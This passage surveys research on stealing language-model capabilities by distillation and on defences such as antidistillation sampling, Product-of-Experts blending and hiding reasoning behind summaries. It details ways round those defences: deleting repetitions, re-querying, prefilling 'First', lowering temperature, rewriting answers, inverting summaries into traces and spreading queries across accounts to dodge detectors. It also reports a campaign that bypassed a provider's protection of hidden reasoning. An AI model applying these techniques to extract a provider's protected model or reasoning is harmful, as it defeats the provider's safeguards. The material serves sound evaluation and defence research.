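Like prediction poisoning for image classifiers, the method relies on a stand-in for the attacker's student. The provider uses this proxy student, a small open model, to estimate which tokens would do harm in training. It first computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters φ would most increase its error on a task worth protecting, such as mathematics. Then, for every possible next token y, it calculates:

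Δ(y) = [log p(y; φ + εg) − log p(y; φ − εg)] / 2ε

Here p(y; φ) is the probability the proxy gives the token, and ε is a small step. Δ(y) is positive if the token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at the task. Training the proxy to make such a token more likely also makes the proxy worse at the task. Both effects depend on how closely g aligns with the direction that makes the token more likely.

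The target then picks each token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p_target(y) / τ + λ · Δ(y))

The temperature τ works as usual, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling.

Suppose the target samples between two tokens at a temperature of 1, and λ · Δ is 1 for the harmful token and 0 for the other. The harmful token's weight grows by a factor of about 2.72. If its original probability was 5%, it rises to 12.5%. If it was 45%, it rises to 69%, which makes the harmful token the more likely one. The defence therefore changes the sampling probabilities most when the two tokens were already close in probability.

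### The original attacker

Libon and colleagues repeated the original test with the same models and data. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The provider used Qwen2.5-3B as a proxy for the attacker's student, which was actually Llama-3.2-3B, so it had guessed the wrong model family, as it might in practice. The attacker had 5,231 problems, 70% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The attacker sent each problem once, received only text, and trained the student on the unchanged answers. In threat-model notation, Q = D = 5,231, and P is prompt in, text out.

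A larger λ lowers both models' accuracy, but the student's more. Libon and colleagues call the defence usable as long as the target still solves at least 70% of the problems, about 20 percentage points below its undefended accuracy. The target reaches this limit at λ = 0.107, where the defence cut the student's accuracy by roughly 40% and left it worse than before training. The evidence for the defence is that raising the temperature enough to make the target 20 points less accurate barely affects the student. Below, "full recovery" means that the student does as well as one trained on answers from an equally inaccurate target with ordinary sampling.

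### Deleting the repetitions

Many of the falsified answers are visibly damaged. In one, generated at λ = 0.0868, the target correctly calculated that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then wrote the stray word "Palest" and a long column of "xD". Repetition makes further repetition more likely, so such passages often continue until the answer reaches its maximum length.

Libon and colleagues wrote a simple script to remove repeated text from the answers. In three passes, it shortens runs of identical characters, drops repeated lines and reduces repeated sequences of up to six tokens to one. The script needs no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. It clearly raised the student's accuracy at all five strengths they tested, from λ = 0.0553 to 0.107. Training on the raw answers made the student worse at the larger strengths, but training on the cleaned answers improved it at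 every strength.

Since the clean-up leaves Q, D and P unchanged, the original test overstated the defence even under its own threat model.

Cleaning worked better still when GPT-4o mini marked further tokens for deletion. The student then lost only about as much accuracy as the target had lost. Discarding all answers with a wrong final result helped only marginally, and adding "hmm" and "wait" to imitate natural reasoning hardly helped at all.

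### Asking again

An attacker can also resend a problem when the answer is wrong. With Q fixed at 5,231, each repeat leaves one more problem unasked, and the student did about as well as with the clean-up alone. Libon and colleagues then raised Q in steps to 4D, or 20,924 queries, with up to two repeats per problem in each round. The extra queries were used to ask the remaining problems and replace wrong answers. The training set still held at most one answer per problem.

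The student improved steadily as Q grew. At the three smallest strengths (λ = 0.0553, 0.0632 and 0.0711), 2D was enough for almost full recovery. At strengths far above the usable range, more queries barely helped, because the target rarely produced a clean answer however often the attacker asked.

These budgets are small. If an answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, going from D to 4D adds about $118 to the attacker's bill. The largest campaign in Anthropic's February report had over 13 million exchanges, enough for the 4D attack on about 620 problem sets of this size. That campaign covered coding, tool use and probably many narrower tasks, so the number of queries per skill is unknown. Nothing in the reported campaigns suggests that attackers stop at Q = D.

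### The budget an honest customer would need

Libon and colleagues also propose a way to choose Q without guessing how much an attacker can spend. Antidistillation sampling makes the target wrong more often for everybody, so honest customers sometimes have to repeat a question to get a correct answer. A provider has to allow repeat queries to serve these customers, and an attacker can use the same allowance. The matched-utility budget therefore sets Q to D multiplied by the average number of attempts an honest customer needs to get a correct answer.

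If the target had a 70% chance of solving each problem, a customer would need 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 attempts per problem on average, which gives Q ≈ 7,500. Real problems differ in difficulty, and the hard ones raise the average. With a 95% chance on half of the problems and 45% on the other half, the target would still be right 70% of the time, but customers would need 1.64 attempts. Libon and colleagues counted only problems that the target solved within 16 attempts (over 90% of problems in the usable range), so the true budget is larger than the one they used.

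A stronger defence causes more wrong answers, which justifies a larger budget. At the higher strengths in the usable range, the matched-utility budget brought the student close to full recovery. Libon and colleagues interpolated these results from the fixed budgets. Under ordinary sampling, the same procedure changed almost nothing.

The argument is good against a provider that falsifies everybody's answers, but a customer who can't tell that an answer is wrong has no reason to ask again. The argument also justifies only the ratio of Q to D. A provider might accept repeated attempts at one problem and still refuse to let an unverified account send 5,231 of them.

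### One prefilled token

Finally, Libon and colleagues changed the interface by letting the attacker prefill every answer with "First". This one token raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student's accuracy almost fully recovered at all five strengths of the defence.

The defence often inserts a stray token at the start of an answer, which the prefill prevents. A sensible opening also concentrates the target's probability on fewer next tokens. In the two-token example, this lowers the harmful token's probability from 45% to 5%. Libon and colleagues confirmed that the defence changed the target's most likely token at fewer positions when the answer began with "First".

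The table summarises what each step added. All rows after the first include the deletion of repetitions.

| Attacker | Query budget | λ from 0.0553 to 0.0711 | Larger λ, up to 0.107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on answers as received | 5,231 | Student clearly weakened | Student worse than before training |
| Deletes repetitions | 5,231 | Large improvement | Student better than before training |
| Re-queries wrong answers | 5,231 | Little further change | Little further change |
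| Re-queries wrong answers | 10,462 to 20,924 | Almost full recovery | Improves as Q grows |
| Also prefills "First" | Up to 20,924 | Almost full recovery | Almost full recovery |

Cleaning and re-querying thus accounted for most of the recovery, and the prefill then supplied the rest. Withdrawing the prefill option, as Anthropic has for its newer models, blocks only the attack in the last row. Libon and colleagues take the withdrawal as a sign that providers see their interfaces as a security matter. A provider could also have other reasons, since a prefill can help people bypass a model's refusals.

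Temperature may matter as much as prefill, although Libon and colleagues didn't vary it for the attacker. In the formula for antidistillation sampling, the temperature divides the target's log-probabilities but not the term λ · Δ(y). If an attacker could set the temperature close to zero, the log-probabilities would outweigh that term and the defence would have almost no effect. A provider would have to fix the temperature or adjust λ to match.

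### The answer key

An attacker can re-query wrong answers only if they know which ones are wrong. Libon and colleagues could check because GSM8K comes with solutions. Someone trying to copy a model's ability on new or unpublished problems may have no answer key, and Q, D and P don't specify whether the attacker has one.

An attacker without an answer key could check the target's answers in other ways, but each has limits. They could send every problem five times and trust the most common result. That would take 26,155 queries, more than the largest budget in the experiment, and it fails where the target repeats the same mistake. For programming tasks, they could run the code against tests if they have them. They could also have another strong model judge the answers, but then some of the student's ability may come from the judge.

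An answer key is still much easier to obtain than the full answers. For a word problem, the key is a single number, while the student learns from the whole worked solution. It is therefore reasonable to assume that some attackers have a key, provided that the threat model includes this assumption. The simplest way to include it would be to state, next to D, the number of inputs for which the attacker can verify an answer. Deleting repetitions doesn't require a key, so that part of the result holds for any attacker.

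### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues kept the queries and the interface as they were and let the attacker change only the training. They describe the conflict as a minimax game, in which the provider picks the version of the target that leaves the attacker with the smallest best result:

minimise over released models, within ε of the original: the maximum over the student's weightings, within ρ of the released answers, of the average v(x, y)

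As before, v(x, y) is the value to the student of answer y to prompt x. The budget ε protects customers by limiting how far the released model may depart from the original. The budget ρ limits how much the attacker may favour some answers over others, and at ρ = 0 the student is passive. Both limits use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because the attacker can only reweight answers, they can't give weight to one that the target would never produce.

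For a fixed v, the provider's best reply is to multiply the original probability of each answer by exp(−λ · v), which makes useful answers rarer. The attacker's best reply for the same v is to weight each answer by exp(η · v), as the adaptive student does. Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's reply when v is how much a training step on the answer would reduce the student's error.

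The adaptive student needs its own estimate of v. During training, it compares the effect of each answer in a small batch with the direction that would reduce its error on the task, measured for example on a held-out set of solved problems. Such a set is another resource that Q, D and P do not cover. Answers that repeat one word over and over get a low weight, so the method partly replaces the deletion script. But Allouah and colleagues report that simple filtering helped the student much less than reweighting did.

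They also designed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts. It estimates v as log p_target − log p_proxy, on the theory that an answer is worth copying if the target finds it much more likely than a small model does. With this estimate, the provider's best reply becomes a blend of the two models:

p_target^(1 − γ) × p_proxy^γ

The provider blends the target's and the proxy's probabilities token by token. For example, suppose there are only two candidate tokens and γ is 0.5. If the target gives one token 80% and the proxy gives it 40%, the blend gives it about 62%. The provider has to run the proxy at each step but doesn't need its gradients.

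Allouah and colleagues used the same target, proxy and student as Libon and colleagues, and added MATH, a harder set of problems. Accuracies are in per cent, and time is relative to the undefended target.

| Problems | Defence | Target | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.052 | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
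| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts, γ = 0.65 | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts, γ = 0.75 | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the provider's accuracy by 5 points and the passive student's by 23. Against the adaptive student, the provider still loses 5 points, but the student loses only about 5. Antidistillation sampling beats Product-of-Experts by five points against the passive student but trails it by two against the adaptive one. Each figure has a standard error of more than one point, so the two-point difference could be chance, but Product-of-Experts is clearly cheaper to run.

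Customers may also prefer Product-of-Experts. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how well a reader could follow and check the reasoning, and Product-of-Experts received more high grades than antidistillation sampling on both problem sets. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin largely agreed with the model's grades.

Reweighting and re-querying both exploit the fact that some of the falsified answers are still good. Attackers who reweight give the good answers more weight, while those who re-query keep asking until they get them. Neither paper combines the two methods, so an attacker who used both, along with a prefill, might do better than any in these tests.

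### Reinforcement learning after poisoned traces

All these tests end when the student finishes learning from the target's answers. A developer who wants the best possible model would probably train the student further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a realistic threat model has to include this further training. They compared training methods on small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On all five models where they tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, the combination gave a better student than either method alone.

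They then distilled students from targets protected by antidistillation sampling and trained the students on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning (RL). They used three levels of poisoning for a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and only the two lower levels for Llama-3.2-3B. The target lost 10% of its accuracy at the low level, 30% at the mild level and 86% at the high level. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after RL.

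| Answers used for distillation | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Llama before RL | Llama after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poisoning | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High poisoning | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

For the Qwen student, the defence seems to work until reinforcement learning begins. Mild poisoning initially lowers the student's score by over seven points, but this loss disappears by the end of training. Only the high level of poisoning does lasting damage, but it also removes 86% of the target's accuracy, and no provider could sell access to such a model.

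But the first row weakens this result. A Qwen student that never saw the target's answers reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, so even undefended answers added only 0.3 points in the end, leaving hardly any benefit for the defence to remove. The students may have ended up with similar scores because they all learned the same things from reinforcement learning, regardless of what the target's answers had taught them.

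Llama is the better test because distilling from undefended answers still added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. The gaps persisted and grew, with low poisoning lowering the student's score by 1.4 points before reinforcement learning and 5.6 points after it. Both poisoned students finished below the one that had skipped distillation, so this attacker would have done better not to use the API. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students may simply have had a worse target to learn from. They are more cautious than their title, acknowledging that the defence can be effective in some cases.

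The results from the two students show that measurements taken directly after distillation can mislead in either direction. They don't establish that reinforcement learning generally undoes the poisoning. Javaheri and colleagues apply the same argument to reasoning traces rebuilt from summaries, where the defence withholds information instead of corrupting it.

### Whether local computation is free

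The attackers in these studies do very different amounts of work on their own machines, and the framework of Libon and colleagues treats all of it as free. Deleting repetitions takes a short script and an ordinary computer. Reweighting adds calculations to a training run that the attacker has to do anyway. Treating both as free is fair, because any attacker able to train the student could also take these steps.

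Reinforcement learning is harder to justify. The student has to attempt each problem many times, and Javaheri and colleagues call this the most computation-intensive part of training after the initial phase. With four data-centre processors, they lacked the compute to do it for models above 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also needs problems with checkable answers, so the attacker must again have an answer key.

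Whether this cost counts against the attack depends on what the attacker would have done without the target. A company that already trains its models with reinforcement learning would pay for it anyway, so the step adds nothing to the cost of extraction. For such a company, the right baseline is a student given the same reinforcement learning but no answers from the target. Against that baseline, the Qwen student gains almost nothing from extraction, with or without the defence. But a defence that forces the attacker to add reinforcement learning may well deter an individual who hoped to get a capable model from 5,000 API calls and one cheap training run.

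### What a provider can afford

A provider could defeat most of these attackers by raising λ, but its customers would get less accurate answers. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss of accuracy would be too much for a commercial service. By that standard, much of the range that Libon and colleagues call usable would be unacceptable, and the attacks were most successful at the lower values of λ that a provider could accept.

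The provider also can't rely on a value of λ that was safe in someone else's experiment. At about 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter target of Allouah and colleagues lost five points on GSM8K, while the small Qwen target of Javaheri and colleagues lost 30% of its accuracy. When *Antidistillation is Cheap* applied the defence to Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the text degenerated badly at 0.017. Even at 0.015, about a tenth of the answers contained repetition loops and nearly a fifth had no final result.

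One way out is to falsify answers only for customers whom a detector has flagged. Honest customers then keep the original model, and the argument for the matched-utility budget no longer applies, because they don't need any extra attempts. *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes a defence for this situation. To build it, the provider collects 200 pairs of answers in a plain and an unusual style and records the average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases. Adding this difference back while the model writes pushes it towards the unusual style. There are four styles:

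- **Scratchpad**: informal thinking aloud.
- **Distractor**: a digression on an unrelated subject before the solution.
- **Dead-end**: a wrong attempt, which the model then retracts.
- **Jargon**: dense technical language.

The system picks a style at random for each request, so an attacker who repeats a prompt doesn't see a consistent pattern. The system needs no proxy student. On a set of 20 problems, it took 18% longer than the undefended model, while antidistillation sampling took more than three times as long.

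The protection is modest. Student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost about 6% to 12% of their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, and much less on multiple-choice questions. With obviously broken answers removed, the effect was similar to that of antidistillation sampling.

In the paper's own adaptive tests, the damage persisted after automatic paraphrasing, which replaces words and reorders sentences but leaves digressions and false starts in place. But students learned well again after a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rewrote the answers. It had only a generic instruction to cut irrelevant passages, keep every calculation and write plainly, and it wasn't told which styles to expect. After rewriting, the long-winded styles that had done the most harm became especially good training material. The rewriter was larger than any of the students, so it may have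 contributed some ability of its own, although its instructions forbade it to change any facts or results. Anyone who can run a large distillation campaign can also run a 14-billion-parameter open model.

The defence also depends on the detector that triggers it. To simulate a detector that misses some queries, the researchers altered only part of the training set. When half of the answers or fewer were in an unusual style, the students did about as well as with no defence, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. An attacker who spreads the queries evenly over eight accounts and keeps four of them unflagged would therefore lose almost nothing, even without rewriting any answers.

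## Hiding and summarising a model's reasoning

A provider can hide a reasoning trace instead of falsifying it. Google's API still returned full traces when the s1 researchers collected their data. By 2026, Javaheri and colleagues found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs all returned the unaltered final answer with a summary of the reasoning.

The summaries vary in length and style. In one example from Javaheri and colleagues, the question is how many different orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas in. GPT-5 mini's summary was the longer one and checked the result by a second method. Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained little more than the formula, 7! / (3! · 2! · 2!) = 210, but it still included the idea that solves the problem.

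Summaries leave out more on harder questions. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens and that the hidden traces were typically about four times as long.

Providers have several reasons for hiding traces. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls them a prime target for distillation. Traces can also expose confidential system prompts, safety policies or private information, and summaries reportedly help keep models from leaking memorised passwords. A summary still gives customers some idea of how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows whether the summaries are specifically designed to resist distillation.

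### Trace inversion

Instead of training the student directly on the summaries and answers, an adaptive attacker can first turn them back into something like full traces. Zhang and colleagues do this with trace inversion, which needs a helper, a public reasoning model whose traces are visible:

1. The attacker collects the helper's traces and answers for 10,000 questions.
2. Another model shortens these traces into summaries that resemble the target's.
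3. The attacker trains an inversion model to write the full trace when given the question, the summary and the answer.
4. The attacker sends the target 10,000 different questions. The inversion model writes a trace for each reply, and the student trains on these traces and the target's answers.

The queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. Zhang and colleagues tried two helpers, the full R1 and a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both already tuned to follow instructions. The table gives their percentage accuracy on MATH500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics).

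| Student trained on | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Inverted traces, weak helper | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| Inverted traces, R1 as helper | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
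| R1's own traces, no queries to GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Summarising appears to be an excellent defence against the passive attacker, but not against one who uses inversion. Training on the summaries severely reduced both students' performance, possibly because they learned to write short recaps instead of working through the problems. Inversion reversed this, raising the Qwen student's JEEBench score from 1.6% to 31.6% even with the weak helper.

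But the same student scored 28.3% before this training, so the attacker with the weak helper gained only about three points. The Llama student gained almost nothing on JEEBench and six points on MATH500. With R1 as the helper, the Qwen student gained 15 points on JEEBench, but it gained just as much from R1's own traces, and the Llama student did better with those. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so an attacker who had R1 had little reason to query GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any helper the attacker can find, but the gains were small when they tested that case with the weak helper.

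Training on inverted traces didn't raise either student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the traces' mathematical style and to differences in format.

They also attacked R1 itself, treating its traces as hidden. The Qwen student scored 28.3% on JEEBench before training and 43.7% after training on R1's real traces. With the weak helper, it reached 29.7% when the inversion model was given only answers and 36.3% when the inversion model was given summaries, so the summaries supplied most of the attack's gain. A provider that returns no summary is therefore considerably better protected against an attacker with a weak helper.

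### Expanding summaries without training

Javaheri and colleagues tried a simpler method. They took a small general-purpose model with no special training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave it the question and summary, and asked it to write out the full working. They then trained a student on the expanded summaries and further trained it with reinforcement learning (RL).

They first compared expanded summaries with the real traces using an open target, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose reasoning another model summarised. The student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. In the table, "harder problems" is the average of the scores on MATH500 and a similar set, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. All figures are percentages.

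| Student trained on | Harder problems, before RL | Harder problems, after RL | GSM8K, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the target | 2.9 | 16.1 | 40.7 |
| Full traces | 13.1 | 21.5 | 48.7 |
| Expanded summaries | 10.4 | 21.8 | 36.7 |

On the harder problems, summarising the traces held the student back slightly at first, but the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning (RL). On GSM8K, the student trained on expanded summaries finished 12 points behind the one trained on full traces, and also behind the one that had learned nothing from the target. Javaheri and colleagues concentrate on the harder problems, arguing that attackers want abilities they don't already have. A second round of distillation and RL closed the GSM8K gap, but left the student trained on expanded summaries about two points behind on the harder problems.

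When the expander wrote solutions without seeing any summaries, its traces brought no gain after RL, so the useful information came from the target. A student trained on the unexpanded summaries improved at first but lost that gain after RL. Testing only after distillation would therefore have overstated the leakage from plain summaries and understated the leakage from expanded ones.

### Three commercial models

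Javaheri and colleagues then collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and expanded them in the same way. For comparison, they obtained the hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through a security weakness, which they reported to the companies. Google had already fixed the weakness in its models, so they had no hidden traces to compare with the Gemini result.

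After RL, students trained on expanded summaries from Claude and GPT-5 mini performed about as well as students trained on the hidden traces. The exception was again GSM8K, where training on expanded summaries sometimes gave slightly worse results for GPT-5 mini, though it gave better results for Claude. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that summaries reveal enough to copy the reasoning, and infer that the same is probably true for Gemini.

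But the experiment is only a mild test of the defence. Half of Claude's hidden traces were no longer than 175 tokens, so summarising them could remove little. The student was also too small to benefit much from a strong target. Averaged over all three problem sets, it scored 24.3% with RL alone, 28.8% when it had first trained on GPT-5 mini's hidden traces, and 29.1% with Claude's. It scored 30.5% with traces from the open Qwen model, which anyone can generate for free.

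The finding is also based on only one student model. Qwen students reached the same final score whether they had trained on full traces, expanded summaries or nothing from the target. Two other small models performed too poorly to be informative.

In a separate experiment with summaries from commercial models, Allouah and colleagues found that even passive students recovered "nontrivial capability". This contrasts with the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw, so training directly on summaries isn't always harmful. Allouah and colleagues conclude that providers shouldn't assume summarising is enough by itself.

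### Useful traces and faithful traces

A rebuilt trace may bear little resemblance to the reasoning the target actually produced. For an attacker who wants capability, this doesn't matter. During distillation, the student's parameters change to minimise:

−log p(trace, answer | question)

The formula contains whatever trace the attacker supplies, not the target's hidden trace. A made-up trace is good training material if its steps are correct and the student can learn from them.

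It can even be better than the original. In the tests on R1, a Llama student scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on traces rebuilt from answers alone, and 59.6% after training on the real ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that R1's real traces contain dead ends and backtracking, while an inversion model that already knows the answer writes a more direct solution. (This inversion model had learned from R1's own traces, an advantage that an attacker facing a closed model wouldn't have.)

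An attacker who wants information in the reasoning trace, such as a confidential system prompt, needs the real trace. Hiding it protects against that attacker even if a student model could learn mathematics equally well from an invented trace.

Reinforcement learning lowers the standard for a useful trace further. It can strengthen a correct solution only if the student sometimes finds one. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is:

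pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the student's chance p of solving a problem on one attempt is 0, it never earns a reward. If distillation raises p to 2%, the student has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, which would give reinforcement learning a rewarded attempt to learn from. A test directly after distillation would show only 2% accuracy on that problem, so the defence would appear to have worked.

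Javaheri and colleagues found that RL usually improved accuracy on the first attempt more than distillation did, while distillation did more to raise pass@k for large k. They tentatively suggest that RL concentrates probability on approaches that already work, while distillation spreads it over many approaches, including some that lead to mistakes, because it heavily penalises the student for giving any of the target's solutions a very low probability.

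### The best evidence for hiding traces

OpenAI has tested its defence against a student that received further training after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues point out that an evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stopped after distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes training two students from the same pre-trained model. One learned from what a customer sees, namely final answers, reasoning summaries and the target's tool use. The other also learned from the exact reasoning traces. The training tasks came from programming and defensive cybersecurity.

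After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Results after reinforcement learning were more mixed. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), that student then led only with the most computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports more generally that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, meaning more computation per answer.

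OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. These results are the strongest evidence for the defence, because the advantage partly survived reinforcement learning in a field where copying could be dangerous. An attacker who wants to find software vulnerabilities may well be willing to pay for the extra computation. But the comparison measures only what the exact traces add to the visible outputs, which may already teach a student a great deal. An attacker with a smaller computing budget would have done worse with the traces than without them.

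### Hidden reasoning that got out

All this assumes that the trace stays hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) disclosed a campaign to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of working through a task. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or got into a database.

The activity began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later linked over 15,000 users to similar activity. It says it had fully disrupted this cluster by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that the requests were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate, so we don't know how much reasoning the operators obtained. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts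 to people associated with Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

There is firmer evidence that such extraction is possible. Independent researchers had reported related weaknesses, and OpenAI confirmed them. When Javaheri and colleagues obtained hidden traces for their own experiments, over 99% of the traces matched the length the provider had reported for billing.

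The interface profile P in a provider's documentation can therefore differ from the one an attacker has in practice. Tests in which the attacker sees only summaries provide little evidence about how a defence performs against a stronger attacker who can get the full trace.

OpenAI responded by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening its sign-up controls and watching for related networks. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that it also strengthened the protection of hidden reasoning across users, organisations and model families. Some of the work depends on OpenAI's partners, because the versions of the models they host need the same protections.

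In November, OpenAI reported new results from internal tests with automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses. When the attackers tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra under its first safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate dropped from 22.9% to 0.9%.

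If the first pair of rates applied to each request separately, an attacker who wanted 1,000 traces, the number used to train the s1 student, would once have needed about 1,850 requests and would now need 500,000. The largest campaign Anthropic reported was 26 times that size, so a well-funded attacker might still collect enough traces. But the provider would have far more suspicious requests from which to detect the attempt.

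### What honest customers lose

Unlike antidistillation sampling, summarising doesn't change the final answer, so customers lose no accuracy, but they can't fully check how the model reached it. Someone reviewing a proof can read the finished argument, but a summary may not mention that the model considered a counterexample and dismissed it for a bad reason. Customers also pay for the hidden tokens and have to trust the provider's count.

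A provider could limit the loss by including more of the model's reasoning in the answer or the summary. But Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants the steps of a proof and an attacker who wants to train a student model on them send the same request. Leaving out steps makes the attacker do more work and gives the researcher a worse answer. Javaheri and colleagues think competition will keep providers from leaving out too much, because customers would choose a more useful model over a better-protected one.

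They make an exception for narrow, dangerous fields. Anthropic blocks Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly stopped a rival from distilling those skills. Customers with legitimate security questions also get no answer, and no reasoning they could check.

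## Comparing attacks and defences under matched conditions

Results from two papers often can't be compared directly, even when the set-ups look as similar as the *ModelGuard* and *QUEEN* tests of bird classifiers. Several groups have therefore re-run published methods under common conditions, and some of the original claims didn't hold.

### A baseline without the same resources

One such review covers adversarial examples, not extraction. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, examined 164 attacks that try to fool an image classifier without seeing inside it. They sorted the attacks by four assumptions:

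- whether the attacker can send trial queries before the final image
- whether the API returns only a label, the top few scores or all the scores
- how closely the attacker's own images resemble the target's training data
- whether the attacker has enough of those images to train a useful model.

These axes are similar to Q, D and P, although they reduce the query budget to a yes or no. They give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. These 12 include every case in which the attacker has many images that only partly resemble the target's data, which the researchers consider perhaps the most realistic situation.

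Suya and colleagues also re-tested a claim that the ODS-RGF attack was better than the earlier Square Attack. ODS-RGF guides its search with four public image classifiers that stand in for the target, while the Square Attack searches at random without stand-ins. They gave the Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. Their attacker first makes images that fool the stand-ins, tries these on the target, and runs the Square Attack only on the images that fail.

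| Attack | Use of the four stand-ins | Success rate | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Guide the search | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with stand-ins | Supply a first attempt | 100% | 117 |

When both attacks had the same resources, the older one needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. The original comparison had shown that surrogate models help, but not that ODS-RGF uses them well.

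An attack can also perform poorly even when it uses information that its designers expected to help. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to an API that returns only the top class and its score, and their version outperformed the best attack designed for that interface. But it mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. A defence tested only against attacks that use the score would therefore look stronger than it is.

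### Equal steps and equal time

Many of these attacks improve an image step by step on the attacker's own computer, and researchers usually compare them after the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues object that attackers care about time, and that a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. In one of their tests, the SMI-FGSM attack did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after an equal number of steps, but MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast and was ahead after 30 minutes. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was under 20% at the customary 40 steps and reached nearly 80% in longer runs.

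The ranking of two attacks can also reverse when they are compared by computing time instead of by number of queries. BayesOpt and RayS both use only labels. BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were scarce, but RayS did much better for the same amount of local computing time. An attacker worried about detection would therefore prefer BayesOpt, while one with a slow computer would prefer RayS.

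In practice, this is compatible with the framework of Libon and colleagues, although that framework treats local computation as free. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising, as an attacker with free computing time would. If researchers report how long that took, readers can decide whether a particular attacker could run the attack for that long. For extraction, the running time would also show how much of a student's recovery depends on computationally intensive steps such as reinforcement learning.

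An attacker can't easily tell when to stop. In one experiment, an attack fooled the surrogate models almost immediately, but its success rate against the real target kept rising for roughly ten minutes. Against a target trained on adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps. An evaluator who picks the best step afterwards gives the attacker knowledge that a real attacker might not have.

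### Which extraction attacks can be compared

Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in their review of extraction attacks in a similar way, by what the attacker knows. They distinguish four kinds of data (the same kind as the target's original data, similar images, unrelated images and none), three kinds of output (labels, scores and explanations of a prediction), and whether the student has the target's architecture. This also gives 24 settings. No setting has more than 11 papers, a quarter have none, and more than half have three or fewer.

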